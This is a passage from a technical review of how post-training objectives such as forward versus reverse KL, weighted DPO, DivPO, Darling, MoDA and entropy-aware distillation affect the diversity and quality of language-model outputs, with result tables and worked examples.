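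Reward models can score thousands of stories, but they inherit the flaws of the ratings they are trained on. Chung and colleagues trained one to predict upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer each other's prompts with stories, but upvotes depend partly on how many people saw a story. The reward model also scored stories by GPT-4o and other commercial models above those by the forum's own writers. The commercial models may write better, or the reward model may overvalue polish. Another reward model, ArmoRM, did not penalise answers that broke an explicit five-word limit, so Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to set those answers' scores to zero in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

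Benchmarks increasingly use a language model as the judge. In the creative-writing part of EQ-Bench, the judge scores stories against a checklist with items such as "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche", and the results are converted to an Elo rating, the ranking system used in chess. This method can detect clichés within a story, but because it doesn't compare a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, it can't detect that the model writes the same story every time, even if that story seems original on its own.

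Benchmarks such as NoveltyBench compare repeated answers, but two sets of stories can differ in their words and subjects and still have the same structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tracks each story's emotional arc and type of opening. The range of both narrowed even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) tracks themes, emotions and style across four stages of training in one family of models, because variation in these is part of what fiction is for.

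Simple checks can miss this kind of narrowing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to monitor entropy, the share of distinct word sequences and the spread of rewards, and to suspect collapse if all three fall together. That check would have missed the narrowing in the Olmo 3 stories that Karouzos and colleagues studied, because distinct word sequences became more common while the content became more alike.

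### Indirect evidence about the divergence

The closest thing to a direct test comes from GX-Chen and colleagues, who trained on WildChat requests. Their MARA method gave slightly more distinct answers with a forward penalty than with a reverse one, but the difference could be noise.

Forward KL also did better in *OPD Before RL* (2026), which distilled a model to answer science questions, with answers graded against a rubric. The forward-KL and reverse-KL runs used the same student, teacher, data and random seed. The forward-KL student had higher entropy at every checkpoint and higher scores at most of them. However, the reverse-KL run used the K3 estimator and differentiated it directly. According to Shah and colleagues' analysis, this gives a forward-KL gradient at each token position, estimated from a single sampled token. The experiment may therefore have compared a precise forward KL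 with a noisy estimate of it.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, trained from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, on five sets of general instructions. Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on all five, with an average of 27.30 against 25.65, and an equal mixture of the two scored 27.21. This fits Gu and colleagues' case for reverse KL in small students, but the scores do not measure variety.

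The most instructive case is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, which minimises forward KL to the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, got more varied answers from an objective built on reverse KL. Their method, GEM, minimises

KL(policy‖data) − γ · H(policy),

where H is the policy's entropy. The target is the data distribution raised to the power b = 1/(1 + γ) and rescaled, which is flatter than the data.

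GEM lowers the logits of unlikely words less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Suppose the model gives four possible next words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training text contains the third. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the third word's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the last word's logit falls by 0.1 times the learning rate. GEM uses a sharpened copy of the probabilities for this step. At the main setting of b = 0.7, the last word's logit falls by 0.064 times the learning rate, while the first word's falls by 0.46 times the learning rate instead of 0.4.

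The table compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned with each method on UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers. Win rates are against GPT-4's answers, and a reward model picked the best of 32 responses.

| Training | Win rate, one answer | Win rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.5% | 47.3% |
| GEM, b = 1 | 24.7% | 47.5% |
| GEM, b = 0.9 | 24.7% | 48.3% |
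| GEM, b = 0.7 | 24.9% | 50.4% |

GEM at b = 0.7 also had an entropy of 0.76 per token, against 0.42 for ordinary fine-tuning. The flatter target produced this variety, not the direction of the KL, so the result is not a counterexample to the rule. At b = 1, the entropy bonus vanishes and only reverse KL remains. The update is then identical to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the scores are nearly the same. Li, Chen and colleagues note that without an entropy term, both directions of KL lead to the same solution here.

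### Changing the preference pairs

Chung and colleagues wanted models to learn more from good stories that are unlike the others. They measured each r/WritingPrompts story's average embedding distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. They shifted and scaled these distances into weights with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. For example, average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 could become weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. They multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by the winning story's weight.

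The formula inside the DPO loss stays the same, but the weights change what the policy learns to prefer. Suppose readers are evenly split between a fairly typical story with weight 0.67 and an unusual one with weight 2.67. With these weights, the policy is trained as if 80% of readers preferred the unusual story.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B base models, first on the stories and then on the preferences, and sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. The best model, a Llama trained with weights for both content and style, scored almost as high as GPT-4o on predicted upvotes. Its stories were about as varied in content as the forum writers' stories and slightly less varied in style. The table shows the judges' choices, excluding undecided votes.

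| Question | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | Weighted DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% | 24% | 50% | 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% | 0% | 62% | 26% |

The difference in quality from ordinary DPO was not statistically significant. The judges also barely agreed on which of those two models was more diverse (0.12 on the same scale, against 0.95 for the comparison with GPT-4o). Much of the advantage over GPT-4o may come from the data, because even ordinary DPO on these stories gave more varied results than the commercial models did. The stories come from a forum with many writers, where each prompt can have many replies.

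One prompt began "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now" and allowed the king to be a metaphor. All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt on taking power, and three were about a new king or an heir. The weighted model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits and a young bear prince. These plots are different, but a loss that rewards stories for differing from each other can also reward them for straying from the prompt. At least two of the plots have no obvious king, even a metaphorical one.

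The method needs several stories per prompt. Quality fell when prompts had at most four, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but lost some of the variety.

*Diverse Preference Optimization*, or DivPO, gets its pairs from the model instead of a forum:

1. Sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
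2. Put the answers near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how much of the range each group covers.
3. Choose the most unusual answer in the top group as the winner and the most typical answer in the bottom group as the loser.
4. Train with the ordinary DPO loss at β = 0.1.

At ρ = 0, this is the common practice of pairing the best answer with the worst. The simplest measure of how unusual an answer is, its improbability under the model, worked best in the story test.

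Lanchantin and colleagues used DivPO to train a model to list five keywords for a story with a given title. They report a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO, measured by counting distinct words across 16 lists, with a 6.4% drop in the reward model's score. To produce full stories, they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without further training, to write a paragraph from each list. At ρ = 0.1, the stories were about as good as DPO's and more varied. This shows that varied keywords lead to varied stories, but because the trained model supplied only the keywords, it remains open whether DivPO can train a model to write varied stories directly.

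They also trained the same model on 10,000 WildChat requests and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Distinct words in 32 answers | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,393 | 23.6% |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% |

Up to ρ = 0.4, DivPO recovered the variety that DPO had removed without losing quality. At ρ = 0.5, every answer belongs to one of the two groups, so a mediocre answer can be chosen just for being unusual. The win rate dropped by 11 points, and the answers became nearly twice as long. The added length accounts for some of the extra words.

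### Changing the reward or the prompt

In reinforcement learning, the reward can include variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Darling, which multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes and keeps two thirds of its score. The other two jokes keep their full scores. Because the method multiplies the two terms, an answer has to be both good and different to score well, whereas in a sum the term with the larger scale can dominate.

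They trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat requests. Neither the requests nor the reward model was specific to creative writing.

| Model and training | EQ-Bench creative writing (Elo) | Arena-Hard creative writing (win rate) | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 636 | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 659 | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DivPO | 639 | 54.4% | 4.34 |
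| Llama 3.1 8B, Darling | 905 | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 737 | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GRPO | 1,261 | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Darling | 1,531 | 91.2% | 4.26 |

GRPO made the 8B model much better at winning comparisons but less than half as varied. Darling improved quality more and left the model slightly more varied than the original. The NoveltyBench column is biased toward Darling, because Darling's diversity reward came from a classifier trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own. The EQ-Bench result avoids this problem because its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not given diversity scores. Darling's clearest advantages there were in originality and avoiding cliché. Darling also omits GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, so the reward is not the only difference between the two methods.

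These scores can miss unwanted explanation in an answer. In one example, a user asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet and said that no explanation was necessary. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with at least a sentence of explanation.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) keeps variety separate from the model's normal behaviour. Its method, MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the instructions. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six numbered roles. An answer earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold set by the original model's answers to the same prompt. Training also penalises excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role. Without a role,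 the model gives a single ordinary answer.

In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained Qwen3-8B model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. The next table gives embedding diversity for larger sets of prompts, along with NoveltyBench's quality score. "Thinking" means the model reasons in text before it answers.

| Training | Infinity-Chat: diversity | NoveltyBench: diversity | NoveltyBench: quality |
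|---|---|---|---|
| None, thinking off | 0.132 | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| Darling on WildChat, thinking off | 0.185 | 0.335 | 4.00 |
| DivPO, thinking off | 0.274 | 0.380 | 4.87 |
| MoDA, thinking off | 0.482 | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| None, thinking on | 0.136 | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| DivPO, thinking on | 0.200 | 0.327 | 5.06 |
| MoDA, thinking on | 0.909 | 0.800 | 3.39 |

With thinking off, MoDA improved both diversity and quality. With thinking on, quality fell by almost a third, and diversity was suspiciously high. Jiang and colleagues found distances of about 0.8 to 0.9 between random pairs of answers, most of them to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt should not be that far apart if they all address it, although the comparison is rough because embedding models differ. For Infinity-Chat, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports "quality" as accuracy on seven general tests, such as school mathematics and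 reading comprehension. These tests measure whether the model kept its abilities, but not how good its metaphors are.

The paper also tested which parts of the method matter. Numbered roles without training gave much less variety than the full method. Training for quality alone reduced variety further. Training for diversity alone gave the most variety, but accuracy fell sharply when the model used its roles.

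Some answers also remain similar under the full method. When asked for a book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles gave six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. This set gets the maximum score on a count of distinct answers, even though one of the books is a crime novel that few such lists include and the model seems to have found most of the titles through the word "night".

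| Method | What changes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO (Chung and colleagues) | The weight of each preference pair | As in DPO |
| DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | The choice of preference pairs | As in DPO |
| Darling (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | The reward | Reverse penalty, as in GRPO |
| MoDA (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | The prompt and the reward | Reverse penalty, as in GRPO |

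None of the four needed a mass-covering penalty according to their formulas, although GRPO code often applies a forward penalty on each token. Their success fits the earlier analysis of targets, because changing the reward or the preference data can widen the target when they favour a few answers. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes widening the reference model as well. Its method continues the base model's pretraining on varied creative writing, adds back an adjustable share of the weight changes that taught the original model to follow instructions, and then begins reinforcement learning.

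### A preference for typical text

If the pairs and rewards matter so much, the narrowing may begin with the people who supplied the preferences. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the prompting method Verbalized Sampling, argue that annotators have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text. The test compared answers matched on correctness to separate this bias from a preference for correct text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators still tended to favour the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

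The formula for the target shows how a mild bias can grow. Suppose the reward that annotators' choices imply is

reward(y) = quality(y) + a · log reference(y),

where a measures the bias and the reference model's probabilities stand in for typicality. With the usual reverse penalty, the target is then proportional to

reference(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(quality(y)/β).

If the reference model produces one of two equally good story ideas three times as often as the other, the target without the bias keeps that ratio at 3 to 1. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the ratio becomes 9 to 1, and lowering β to 0.01 raises it to more than 170,000 to 1. More data from the same kind of annotator would not help, and neither would a more accurate reward model, which would reproduce the bias more faithfully. A policy that matched this target perfectly would be just as narrow whether it was trained with forward or reverse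 KL.

Typicality bias cannot fully explain the loss of diversity, because most of Olmo 3's loss came before any preference training. Fine-tuning also does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can leave a model more or less varied than its data, depending on the model and the dataset.

Verbalized Sampling tries to recover the lost variety without retraining. To get a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while an answer to a request for five has to contain a range of jokes.

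The list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for as many answers as possible, using simple questions with countable sets of answers. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers that each model's first 50 answers covered.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's prompt | 88.6% | 89.8% |
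| All answers with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling request, in the system prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama in both positions, but with GPT-4o it made little difference in one position and hurt in the other. The position of the request had a larger effect. These questions have known answers, so the ranking might differ for stories.

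### What covering costs, and who benefits

Fitting a model to varied human stories is mass-covering. Before preference training, Chung and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on the forum's stories with the standard forward-KL loss. The resulting models were more varied than the commercial models but less varied than the human writers. They also had the lowest predicted upvotes of any models tested. Covering the forum's stories includes covering the weak ones, and preference training then raised the scores.

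Covering is riskier in longer texts. If a model gives 0.1% of its probability at each position to tokens that ruin the text, a 20-token riddle comes out intact 98% of the time, but a 1,000-token story only 37% of the time. Zucchet and Linderman showed that a forward-KL student that cannot match its teacher ends up with more entropy than the teacher, which can mean more probability on bad tokens. A novel therefore needs a much lower error rate per word than a riddle, even though both may have countless acceptable versions.

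An entropy bonus can make this worse. When Li, Chen and colleagues added one to ordinary fine-tuning, an answer about Atlantis contained stray fragments such as "éhoFLICT" in the middle of a sentence. The bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, and in a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, most of those make no sense at any given point in the text. Forward KL alone does not add this push. GEM avoids the problem by slowing the decline of unlikely tokens instead of promoting them all.

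A reader who wants one good story has little reason to accept these drawbacks. Variety helps that reader mainly as a means to a better story, for instance when the model drafts 32 stories and a judge picks the best. Variety matters more when many people use the same model. Suppose a model offers one plot to 40% of the writers who ask for help with a story. Among 100 writers, about 40 will receive it, and any two of them have at least a 16% chance of receiving the same plot. If the model chose evenly among 20 plots, the chance would be 5%. Each of the 40 writers may be happy with the plot because none of them sees the other 39 stories.

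In an experiment with writers, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from generative AI could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the assisted stories more similar to one another, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Padmakumar and He (2024) found a similar loss of variety in the content of essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety is visible only when the pieces are read together. A model therefore cannot learn to avoid it from ratings of single stories, which supply most preference data.

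## Choosing the divergence by task, prompt or token

When one model has to write stories, programs and solutions to arithmetic problems, developers can set the divergence separately for each kind of task, each prompt or even each token. To do this, they need a signal they can measure in advance that indicates which divergence will work best in each case. The rule of thumb uses the number of acceptable answers, but researchers have mostly tried other signals, such as the teacher's uncertainty about the next token.

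### Choosing by task

*MAD-OPD* has the most explicit rule for choosing by task. Its students learn by on-policy distillation from two larger models. The teachers answer each problem separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. They then supply next-token probabilities for the student's text with this debate still in view, though the student never sees it. In one training example, a user writes on 6 October about a trip "next month". The teachers settle on November in their debate, so they strongly disfavour the "10" that the student wrote for the month.

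The first proposition in *MAD-OPD* concerns agent tasks, in which a model calls tools over many steps, and compares the largest gradient that one token can produce under each divergence. Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives the first a probability of one in a million. The gradient on the first token's logit is 0.50 under forward KL, 0.14 under Jensen-Shannon and 3.5 under reverse KL. If the teacher's probability falls to one in a trillion, the first two values barely change, but the reverse-KL gradient, which has no upper limit, doubles to 6.9. *MAD-OPD* argues that such large gradients destabilise training when the teacher has information that the student lacks, so the method uses Jensen-Shannon for agent tasks.

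The spikes grow only with the logarithm of the teacher's probability, and the experiments also clipped gradients, which limits the size of each update under any divergence. A bounded gradient can't be the whole explanation, because forward KL has the tightest proven bound of the three divergences but did worst on agent tasks. *MAD-OPD* attributes this result to mixing. A student that covers two strategies may combine the tool name from one with the arguments from the other. But the paper recommends reverse KL for code because it avoids mixing, so the same reasoning would favour reverse KL on agent tasks.

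The second proposition, about code, assumes a teacher that divides its probability among several complete ways of writing a program, such as recursion and a loop. According to the proposition, a student trained with reverse KL settles on the most common way, one trained with forward KL keeps them all and splices them together, and one trained with Jensen-Shannon falls in between. By the proof's own account, a student free to set every probability could match the whole mixture, so settling on one way depends on reverse KL only weakly correcting the options the student neglects during training.

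The claim about splicing also depends on the student having limited abilities. A student that can keep the alternatives separate may start with recursion half the time and still finish each program consistently.

The researchers tested the rule by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters, changing only the divergence. The agent score averages three benchmarks, and the code scores are pass@1.

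| Divergence | Agent tasks | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.7% | 22.7% | 60.3% | 41.5% |
| Forward KL | 21.7% | 24.3% | 57.0% | 40.7% |
| Reverse KL | 22.2% | 29.8% | 66.4% | 48.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 25.7% | 24.9% | 64.5% | 44.7% |

Each programming problem has many acceptable programs, yet the mode-seeking divergence did best on code, and forward KL left the student slightly worse at it than before training. Agent tasks also allow many acceptable sequences of actions, but Jensen-Shannon did best there. A rule based only on the number of acceptable answers would treat the two tasks alike and lead to a mode-covering divergence for code, where forward KL failed.

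These results come from one student and one set of teachers. Each code score is an average over 16 random seeds, but the seeds vary the sampling, not the training. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench and one of the agent benchmarks to choose which checkpoint to report.

The study compared the divergences only on single attempts, and another of its results suggests that their ranking could change with more attempts. When an 8-billion-parameter student learned from larger teachers, *MAD-OPD* solved 30.7% of LiveCodeBench problems with one attempt, compared with 21.9% for fine-tuning on programs written by the teachers. With the best of 16 attempts, fine-tuning led, 40.6% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises a forward KL, but here it also differed from *MAD-OPD* in using no debate and no student-written text. In the other five combinations, *MAD-OPD* led or tied with 16 attempts.

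For scientific explanations, the evidence leans towards forward KL. *OPD Before RL* trains students on questions such as "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?", and a language model grades their answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for saying that a pH value should be reported with the measurement temperature. The forward-KL student generally scored higher, though the reverse-KL run may in effect have used a noisy forward KL.

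Covering may have helped because of the form of the task. An explanation can include several of the teacher's points, each of which adds to the score, whereas a program that contains parts of several solutions usually fails. *OPD Before RL* did not test this hypothesis.

Higher entropy alone does not explain the result. In a separate test on health questions, students fine-tuned on teacher answers sampled at a higher temperature had higher entropy, but their reward after 200 steps of reinforcement learning was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for students fine-tuned on the standard answers. A student first trained by on-policy distillation with forward KL reached 0.776. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on the reverse-KL student.

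Choosing the divergence by task also assumes that every part of an answer needs the same one. In the pH question, the chemistry is fixed but the order and phrasing can vary. *MAD-OPD* trained separate models for agent tasks and code, so it did not have to combine two divergences in one model, let alone in one answer.

### Choosing by token

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) varies the objective by token. It applies reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL where the entropy of the teacher's next-token distribution exceeds 0.8, which corresponds to about 2.2 equally likely tokens. The added term should make the student learn all the teacher's main options at these high-entropy tokens, while elsewhere the student learns to concentrate on the teacher's top choice.

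They began by observing that a student distilled with reverse KL became less uncertain. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student and had both models solve competition problems. The teacher's entropy was at least 1.0 at 18.5% of tokens, compared with 6.8% for the student. Each model wrote its own solutions, so part of the gap may come from the student reaching fewer uncertain points rather than from overconfidence at the same points.

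Jin and colleagues tried to show why with a small simulation. A student learned to match a fixed distribution over 80 options from single samples, using a reward based on reverse KL. The student's most likely option changed about 7 times during training when the target was sharply peaked and 84 times when it was flatter. They take this as a sign of unstable learning. However, the top option in the flatter target is only 1.2 times as likely as the second, compared with about twice as likely in the sharper one, so even a student close to the target would change its top option more often.

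On six sets of mathematics problems, the entropy-aware method raised average pass@8 over plain on-policy distillation by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. On AIME 2024, the largest student solved 11 of the 30 problems (36.7%) within eight attempts instead of 8 (26.7%), but its single-attempt accuracy fell slightly.

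The most useful comparison varies where the extra forward KL applies. The table averages four of the problem sets for the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

| Objective | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL only | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| Forward KL only | 30.0% | 47.3% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at a random 20% of tokens | 29.4% | 46.4% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at uncertain tokens | 31.7% | 50.7% |
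| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at all tokens | 30.2% | 51.1% |

Adding forward KL only at uncertain tokens gave about the same coverage as adding it everywhere, but raised accuracy by 1.5 points and cut the extra memory by a factor of about seven. Two of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so these differences could be partly noise.

An entropy bonus raised the student's entropy about as much as the entropy-aware method did, but gave lower accuracy on all four sets. Where the teacher was uncertain, the student trained with the bonus also stayed further from the teacher. It spread its probability but put less of it on options that were likely under the teacher's distribution. The entropy-aware method also matched or beat three earlier methods that adjust the balance between the two KL directions according to how the student and teacher differ.

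Entropy is still an imperfect measure of how many answers are acceptable. A teacher that spreads its probability over "so", "thus" and "hence" has high entropy, even though all three words express the same idea. On the open-ended instructions of AlpacaEval 2, the entropy-aware student had a win rate of 29.5%, against 29.9% for plain distillation. Jin and colleagues did not measure functional diversity.

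### An unintended narrowing in the forward term

To save memory, Jin and colleagues compute forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, after rescaling the teacher's probabilities so that these 16 sum to 1. Ni, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReTaCo*, show that this changes the target. If P is the student's total probability on the 16 tokens, the loss equals

KL(teacher‖student, both rescaled to the 16 tokens) − log P.

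The first term is zero once the student has the right proportions among the 16 tokens. The second keeps falling until P reaches 1, so it pushes the student to drop all tokens outside the 16, even if the student already matches the teacher. A term meant to preserve options therefore removes the less likely ones. Reverse KL only partly offsets this pressure. If the teacher spreads its probability evenly over 80 tokens, the 16 kept tokens should have 20%, but the combined objective is lowest when the student gives them 58%.

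The effect depends on how much probability the teacher puts outside the 16 tokens. In Ni and colleagues' mathematics training, this was only about 0.2%. The formula predicts that the student should put even less there, but the entropy-aware student still put about 1.0% there near the end of the measured run, which is too much rather than too little. The bias would matter more for open-ended text if the teacher often has many more than 16 plausible next words.

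ReTaCo adds a seventeenth entry, "everything else", which holds the teacher's remaining probability. It drops the entropy threshold and applies forward KL at every token, along with an estimate of reverse KL whose gradient is correct on average. The table shows accuracy per attempt, averaged over five sets of math problems.

| Student | Reverse KL only | Entropy-aware method | ReTaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
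| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 42.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 39.2% | 39.2% | 44.7% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.2% | 32.3% | 45.1% |

The entropy-aware method helped one student, made no difference to another and hurt the third. It also updates the reverse-KL part differently, so the table compares whole training methods. A narrower test on Qwen3-1.7B changed only one part of ReTaCo, the probability assigned to "everything else". Setting that probability to zero, as the rescaling does, lowered the average from 47.3% to 43.4%, below the 46.1% for reverse KL alone. A version that matched only the proportions among the 16 tokens scored 47.2%.

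So the benefit came mostly from teaching the student the teacher's main options in the right proportions. None of these tests used repeated attempts or measured diversity, so they do not show whether ReTaCo preserves more ways of reaching an answer.

### Where the entropy goes

Methods that act on uncertain or disputed tokens assume that the student loses its variety there. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption by measuring how much entropy the student lost at each sampled token. Most of the loss occurred at tokens to which student and teacher gave nearly the same probability. Each update at these tokens removed very little entropy, but there were so many that together they removed more than the updates at disputed tokens, which formed a smaller second peak.

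To first order, one update on a sampled token y changes the entropy by the learning rate times A · D. Here A is log teacher(y) − log student(y), and

D = Σ p(i)² · (log p(i) + H) − p(y) · (log p(y) + H),

where p is the student's distribution and H its entropy. Suppose the student gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1. D is about −0.04 for the common token and 0.36 for the rare one. Raising the common token therefore lowers entropy, and raising the rare one increases it nine times as much for the same A. The size of the disagreement with the teacher is not enough to predict the effect.

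Yang and colleagues measured agreement only on the sampled token, so the student could still be missing other tokens the teacher favours at the same position. Each teacher was also a copy of its student, trained further with reinforcement learning, so the two should agree at most positions from the start. A larger or unrelated teacher might give a different pattern.

Their remedy shrinks some of the updates and leaves the divergence unchanged. If an update would lower entropy, they multiply it by |teacher(y) − student(y)| / (teacher(y) + student(y)). When the student's probability is 0.6 and the teacher's is 0.66, the factor is about 0.05, so the update nearly vanishes. When the teacher's is 0.06, the factor is 0.82, and most of the update remains. The method needs only the teacher's probability for the sampled token. The averages below cover four mathematics competitions.

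| Method | 4B student: pass@1 | 4B student: pass@16 | 8B student: pass@1 | 8B student: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL only | 41.0% | 63.6% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Entropy-aware method | 42.1% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 67.6% |
| Shrunken updates | 42.2% | 68.4% | 47.8% | 70.0% |

Both remedies improved coverage without reducing precision, and the one with no forward KL improved coverage more. The size of its lead is uncertain because the rows may come from different calculations. Yang and colleagues describe estimating pass@16 from 128 samples per problem, which should rarely give a whole number of solved problems. Yet seven of the eight scores behind the last row's pass@16 averages correspond to whole numbers out of 30, while almost none of the other two methods' scores do. On code, the lead over the entropy-aware method was only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

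### Changing the strength for each sample

Reinforcement learning with a penalty offers another setting to adjust. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, keep the type of divergence fixed and vary the strength of the penalty for each sampled answer. They replace β with

β₀ − A,

where A is the answer's advantage over other answers to the same prompt. In the language-model tests, β₀ was 0.04 and A could range only from −0.04 to 0.04. The best answers therefore incurred no penalty, while the worst incurred twice the usual one. GRPO normally scales advantages so that their typical size is around 1, far beyond these limits. If the code did so here, the penalty would have worked almost like a switch, off for answers above the average and doubled for those below it.

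A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached about five times the reward of one trained with ordinary GRPO. Its entropy fell at first, then rose again before training ended. The reward ratio is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and the same reward model provided both the training signal and the final score. The gain was smaller on audio questions with checkable answers, from 74.2% to 76.0%.

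The advantage ranks answers to a prompt but does not measure how many of them are acceptable. If a prompt has twenty good answers and a few bad ones, the penalty may not apply to any of the twenty. Nothing would then keep them in the same proportions as in the reference model, and the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe could make the common ones even more common. A developer could instead choose β according to the number of acceptable answers. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that this choice would often matter more than the direction of the penalty.

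### What a rule for each prompt would need

The rule of thumb, applied literally, would set the divergence for each prompt from a count of its acceptable answers. The procedure below illustrates what that would involve, and its formula for α is only one simple choice:

1. Sample 64 answers from the base model.
2. Discard those that fail an automatic check or fall below a judge's quality threshold.
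3. Sort the rest into classes that a user would see as different, with a definition suited to the kind of request.
4. Compute the entropy H of the class shares and the effective number of answers, N = exp(H).
5. Set α = 1/N and train on that prompt with the matching alpha-divergence between policy and target.

If every remaining answer belongs to one class, N is 1 and α is 1, which gives reverse KL. If 50 answers remain and fall into classes of 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5, N is about 4.4 and α about 0.23. For a prompt with hundreds of classes, α would be close to 0, which is nearly forward KL.

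Errors in the count do the most harm when the true number is small. Suppose a mathematics problem has one acceptable answer, but the judge wrongly puts 5 of the 50 samples in a second class. N rises to 1.4 and α falls to 0.72. In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiment, a smaller drop in α, from 0.997 to 0.9, reduced first-attempt accuracy by five points. The count can also be too low, which happens when the base model strongly favours one answer. In the earlier example with 20 equally good answers, N was only about 1.8, so α would be 0.55 instead of 0.05. Asking the model for more answers that differ from those it has given would help find the missing ones, but it would not show how likely each should be.

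A correct count can also lead to the wrong choice, as the results for code show. The two German phrases for "thank you" give N = 2, but the covering policy produced bad blends half the time. The procedure would therefore also need to test whether the student can keep the classes separate. Developers could give the student the opening of one answer from each class and check whether it completes them correctly. If it often fails, they should raise α regardless of N, or train on fewer of the classes.

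Choosing α is harder for prompts that mix fixed facts with free form, because one value applies to the whole answer. The pH question may have dozens of good explanations, and a low α would suit their varied order and phrasing. But the same α would also apply to the word that states whether splitting water absorbs or releases heat, where only one option is right.

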